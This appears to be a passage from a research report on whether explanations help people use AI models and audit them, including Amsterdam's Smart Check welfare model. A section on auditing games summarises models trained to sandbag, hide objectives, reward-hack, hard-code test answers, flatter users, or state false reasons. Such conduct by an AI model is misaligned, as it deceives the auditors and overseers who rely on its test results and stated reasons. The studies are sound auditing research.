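There is only weak evidence that explaining a model's uncertainty makes it less likely to mislead people. Participants used wrong verdicts least often (32.1%) with Warren and colleagues' explanations of uncertainty, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confusing.

People do respond to a plain percentage showing how certain a verdict is. In the same experiment, they used 62.6% of verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty, even though the researchers had varied certainty independently of correctness and the percentage couldn't help people spot wrong verdicts. A lender should therefore check that its model is wrong more often when it reports low confidence.

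Showing reviewers a reliable confidence score may not help them. In Jain and colleagues' study, the confidence scores matched the fact-checker's accuracy fairly well and were all low on the 280 difficult sentences. Yet when the verdict was wrong, people who saw it with its confidence score did significantly worse than unaided people.

The same scores were more useful for deciding which cases people should review. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used a majority vote of several people. Accuracy on the full set rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw the quotations and search results. This is one of the few designs in which people and AI together did better than either alone.

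Similar methods helped little when Xu and colleagues tried them on a wider range of tasks. The best result was only 0.4 points above the AI alone. The AI was wrong and the majority of people right on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did not identify those questions well. On tests of detecting deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

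Another option is to give people and AI different parts of a task. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations that divided the work this way did better, though that too is a correlation. Xu and colleagues tried it by having the AI split each question into parts and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not improve on detecting deception, apparently because the AI created parts about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and none about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously.

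A lender can avoid that failure by deciding itself which parts of the work go to the model and which go to the officer. The model can calculate the score, while the officer checks the bank's records and calls the applicant to find out whether the missed payments are real. The officer then has information the model lacks, and does not have to judge from an explanation whether to trust the model's calculation.

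## Do explanations help validators and auditors find faults in a model?

Validators and auditors check whether a model has a fault that will keep producing wrong refusals, such as relying on a feature that predicted default only by coincidence in the training data. They usually have more time than a credit officer, who may have only minutes to decide whether one refusal is wrong. They can also compare thousands of cases and can often rerun the model. Although these advantages ought to make explanations more useful to them, explanations in experiments helped most when people already knew what to look for.

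### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They had planted six common problems. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as a careless engineer might do with missing values. The model then learned to associate being 38 with a high income. Six participants studied an interpretable generalised additive model, and five studied SHAP charts of a model made of decision trees.

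On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, although the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. That average overstates how much the charts helped, because it includes ten people's doubts that a model trained on data from 1994 would work today, which they could have raised without a chart. Four of the problems were errors in preparing the data, such as the false ages and a job category that appeared under three names. Participants noticed these in only 11 of 44 opportunities. One saw the spike at age 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Participants nevertheless rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

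The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. This group had less confidence in the model than the others, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion and no less willing to deploy the model. People who had the interpretable model read their charts more accurately than those who had SHAP, and were more sceptical of the rearranged charts. This gives some support to Rudin's preference for interpretable models.

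### False cues that nobody suspects

A validator who suspects a particular fault can test for it directly. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the reviewer doesn't suspect one. They trained image models to rely on a false cue, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to the task. In one set of hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital tag only to images of children who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to judge age from the tag. The other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

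Feature-attribution maps highlighted the tag in images that contained it. On images without the tag, the maps did not reliably show that anything was wrong, and no method reliably exposed the blur. The maps also tended to highlight the tag when a sound model did not use it, which could lead a validator to reject a good model.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median answers.

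| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warned about possible false cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Effect of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations only moved people from recommending the faulty model to being neutral about it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the output, so the user has to think of the concept first.

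Some later work is more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people who had studied heatmaps from any of three methods became much better at predicting a biased image model's decisions. These results may differ from the earlier ones partly because predicting a model's decisions is a different task from recognising that the model is unfit for use. The ranking of methods also changed with the task, and one of the worst for detecting bias was the best in another test.

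Extra information can make a fault harder to notice. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted whether candidates would pass the US bar exam. The model predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else, and no participant worked out this rule. Among people who saw little more than the candidates' profiles and the predictions, 43% raised concerns about race or gender. Fewer did so in the groups that also received accurate but irrelevant details, and the group with the most detail agreed with the model most often.

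The participants were members of the public who saw only eight cases each, so an auditor should do better. But an auditor could find this fault without an explanation, because counting the predictions by race and sex would show that no Black man passed.

### Auditing exercises on language models

A language model may misbehave only with certain users or on certain topics, so its faults are harder to find by counting errors. Researchers practise finding them in auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden fault and another group searches for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective, a form of reward hacking.

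Auditors did much worse in a game at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave them five models, two of which were sandbagging, or concealing some of their abilities in tests. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring internal activity. They classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging the other three. The internal measurements had correctly identified a sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms, so the auditors found them hard to trust.

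The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would have averaged 2.5. But the opposing team had set out to mislead the auditors, and accidental faults may be easier to find.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They used an AI agent as the auditor because people cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could then make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as a success.

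With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which automatically generated many varied prompts and had no access to the model's internals, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that used the internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models, but made little difference or lowered success on the others.

Like Kaur and colleagues' data scientists, the agent often had the evidence but failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. An internal tool highlighted features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have made the connection.

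### What internal access adds

A tool that inspects a model's internals is worth using only if it reveals something that an auditor could not learn by questioning the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark to measure this. The researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields of information. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the fields. Some models were trained to state their true rule, some to state a false one, and some to give no reasons.

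An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with extra information, and had to predict the rest. The table shows the percentage it got right.

| Extra information | Model not trained to explain | Model states true rule | Model states false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Best gradient-based attribution | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
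| Other internal tools | 73.3–74.9 | 70.7–73.5 | 74.9–75.5 |

A model's stated reasons were more useful than any internal tool when they were true, but an auditor of a real model does not know whether they are. When the stated reasons were missing or false, the best attribution method, which uses the model's gradients, added 4 or 5 percentage points. The other internal tools added almost nothing.

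Attribution was more useful for identifying which fields a rule used. It raised the agent's score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100 for models that had not learned to explain themselves, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields. Identifying the fields may matter more to a validator than predicting every decision, because a validator who learns that a model uses account age can then investigate its effect.

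These benchmarks may underrate some tools. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that training in a hidden behaviour can damage a model in other ways. The researchers retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a different method. The logit lens, an internal tool, tended to help more when a model's general knowledge and conversation had improved more. This is only a correlation, but it means that a tool's failure on a damaged test model is weak evidence about a model in normal use.

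There is also little evidence about how people would use the same tools. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) found that showing more of a model's internal features improved judgements about whether the model had been trained on toxic comments, but a language model simulated the human judges.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, and took unusual care to make it open to checking. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so being wrongly selected was serious.

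The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the precautions Amsterdam took with its welfare model. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of generalised additive model, with 15 features such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but in March 2022 a council of welfare recipients and their advocates called on the city to stop it.

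In January 2023, journalists requested the code, documents and data. The city complied immediately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and later released several versions of the model.

The documents revealed several weaknesses. The city had trained the model on past investigations, which could have passed on investigators' prejudices, and the city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A validator could have predicted from this that the model might flag too many applicants. Because the model was interpretable, the journalists could also see how it would score an invented applicant.

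None of this showed which groups the model would wrongly flag most often. Nationality was not a feature, so the model had no curve for it. The city found this out by running the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and having experts investigate the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and men were 14% more likely than women.

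The city retrained the model after changing the weight given to past cases. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In its entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city listed equal treatment as one advantage of the planned pilot and cited the bias analysis.

From June to August 2023, the city used the retrained model on all new applications. The biases reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was no more effective than caseworkers. The city announced in November 2023 that it would abandon the pilot.

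The reversed bias showed up only in the pilot's outcome data, and Lighthouse Reports could not establish its cause. The excess investigations were more predictable, and the city could have reduced them by raising the score at which the model flagged people.

Outcome data have weaknesses too, because investigators judged which flags were wrong and the direction of a bias can depend on the measure. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly. The city had chosen the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

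The city could inspect everything the model did with its 15 features and still not know whom it would treat unfairly. An opaque model would have needed the same pilot, so the case is not evidence against interpretable models.

### Who computes the explanation

Someone with a stake in a model can supply explanations that hide what it relies on. Even an honest developer has a conflict of interest. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* warns that accountability suffers when the same organisation produces an explanation, judges it and decides what to do about it, because no outsider can force a change. In CK's case, the contradiction between the company's explanation and its actual result emerged only in court.

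One remedy is for the auditor to recompute the explanation from the lender's stored records. Doing so with the lender's own settings shows only that the lender copied its results correctly. The auditor should also choose the cases and the baseline, because a baseline just above the approval cutoff would make the missed payments look irrelevant.

Recomputation requires access to the model, and testing for bias also requires data about people. EU data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests that the city ran on its own computers. The city returned only totals, broken down by characteristics such as gender, citizenship and parenthood.

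Lighthouse Reports suggests that this arrangement could become a template for auditing public-sector models. The journalists still had to trust the city's figures, and when the city reran parts of its own analysis, it could not fully reproduce the results. A regulator or another independent body could run the tests instead, which would reduce the need for trust.

Outcome tests are the best protection against a misleading explanation because they do not rely on one, but they can be expensive. To check the 4-point term for debt and missed payments together, the lender would have to lend to some people it now refuses. For those with older accounts, the model predicts a default rate of 24% with the term and 20% without it. The lender would need about 430 such loans for that difference to be twice the standard error, and roughly 85 to 105 of them would default. A lender would be unlikely to run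 this experiment unless someone had read the formula and questioned the term, so explanations can still help validators decide what to test.

Developers have reasons to resist giving access. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* notes that explanations can expose proprietary details and create privacy risks. Security is a particular concern for fraud-detection models, since applicants who know what raises their score could change their answers to avoid being flagged.

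These objections are stronger against publishing a model than against showing it to a reviewer who must keep it confidential. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction in CK's case when it required companies to show alleged trade secrets to the authority or court. For language models, the *AuditBench* results suggest that a developer could keep the internals private and still allow useful audits. The most successful tool only had to send text to the model, but without the usual chat format, so the developer would have to give auditors more access than an ordinary chat window allows.
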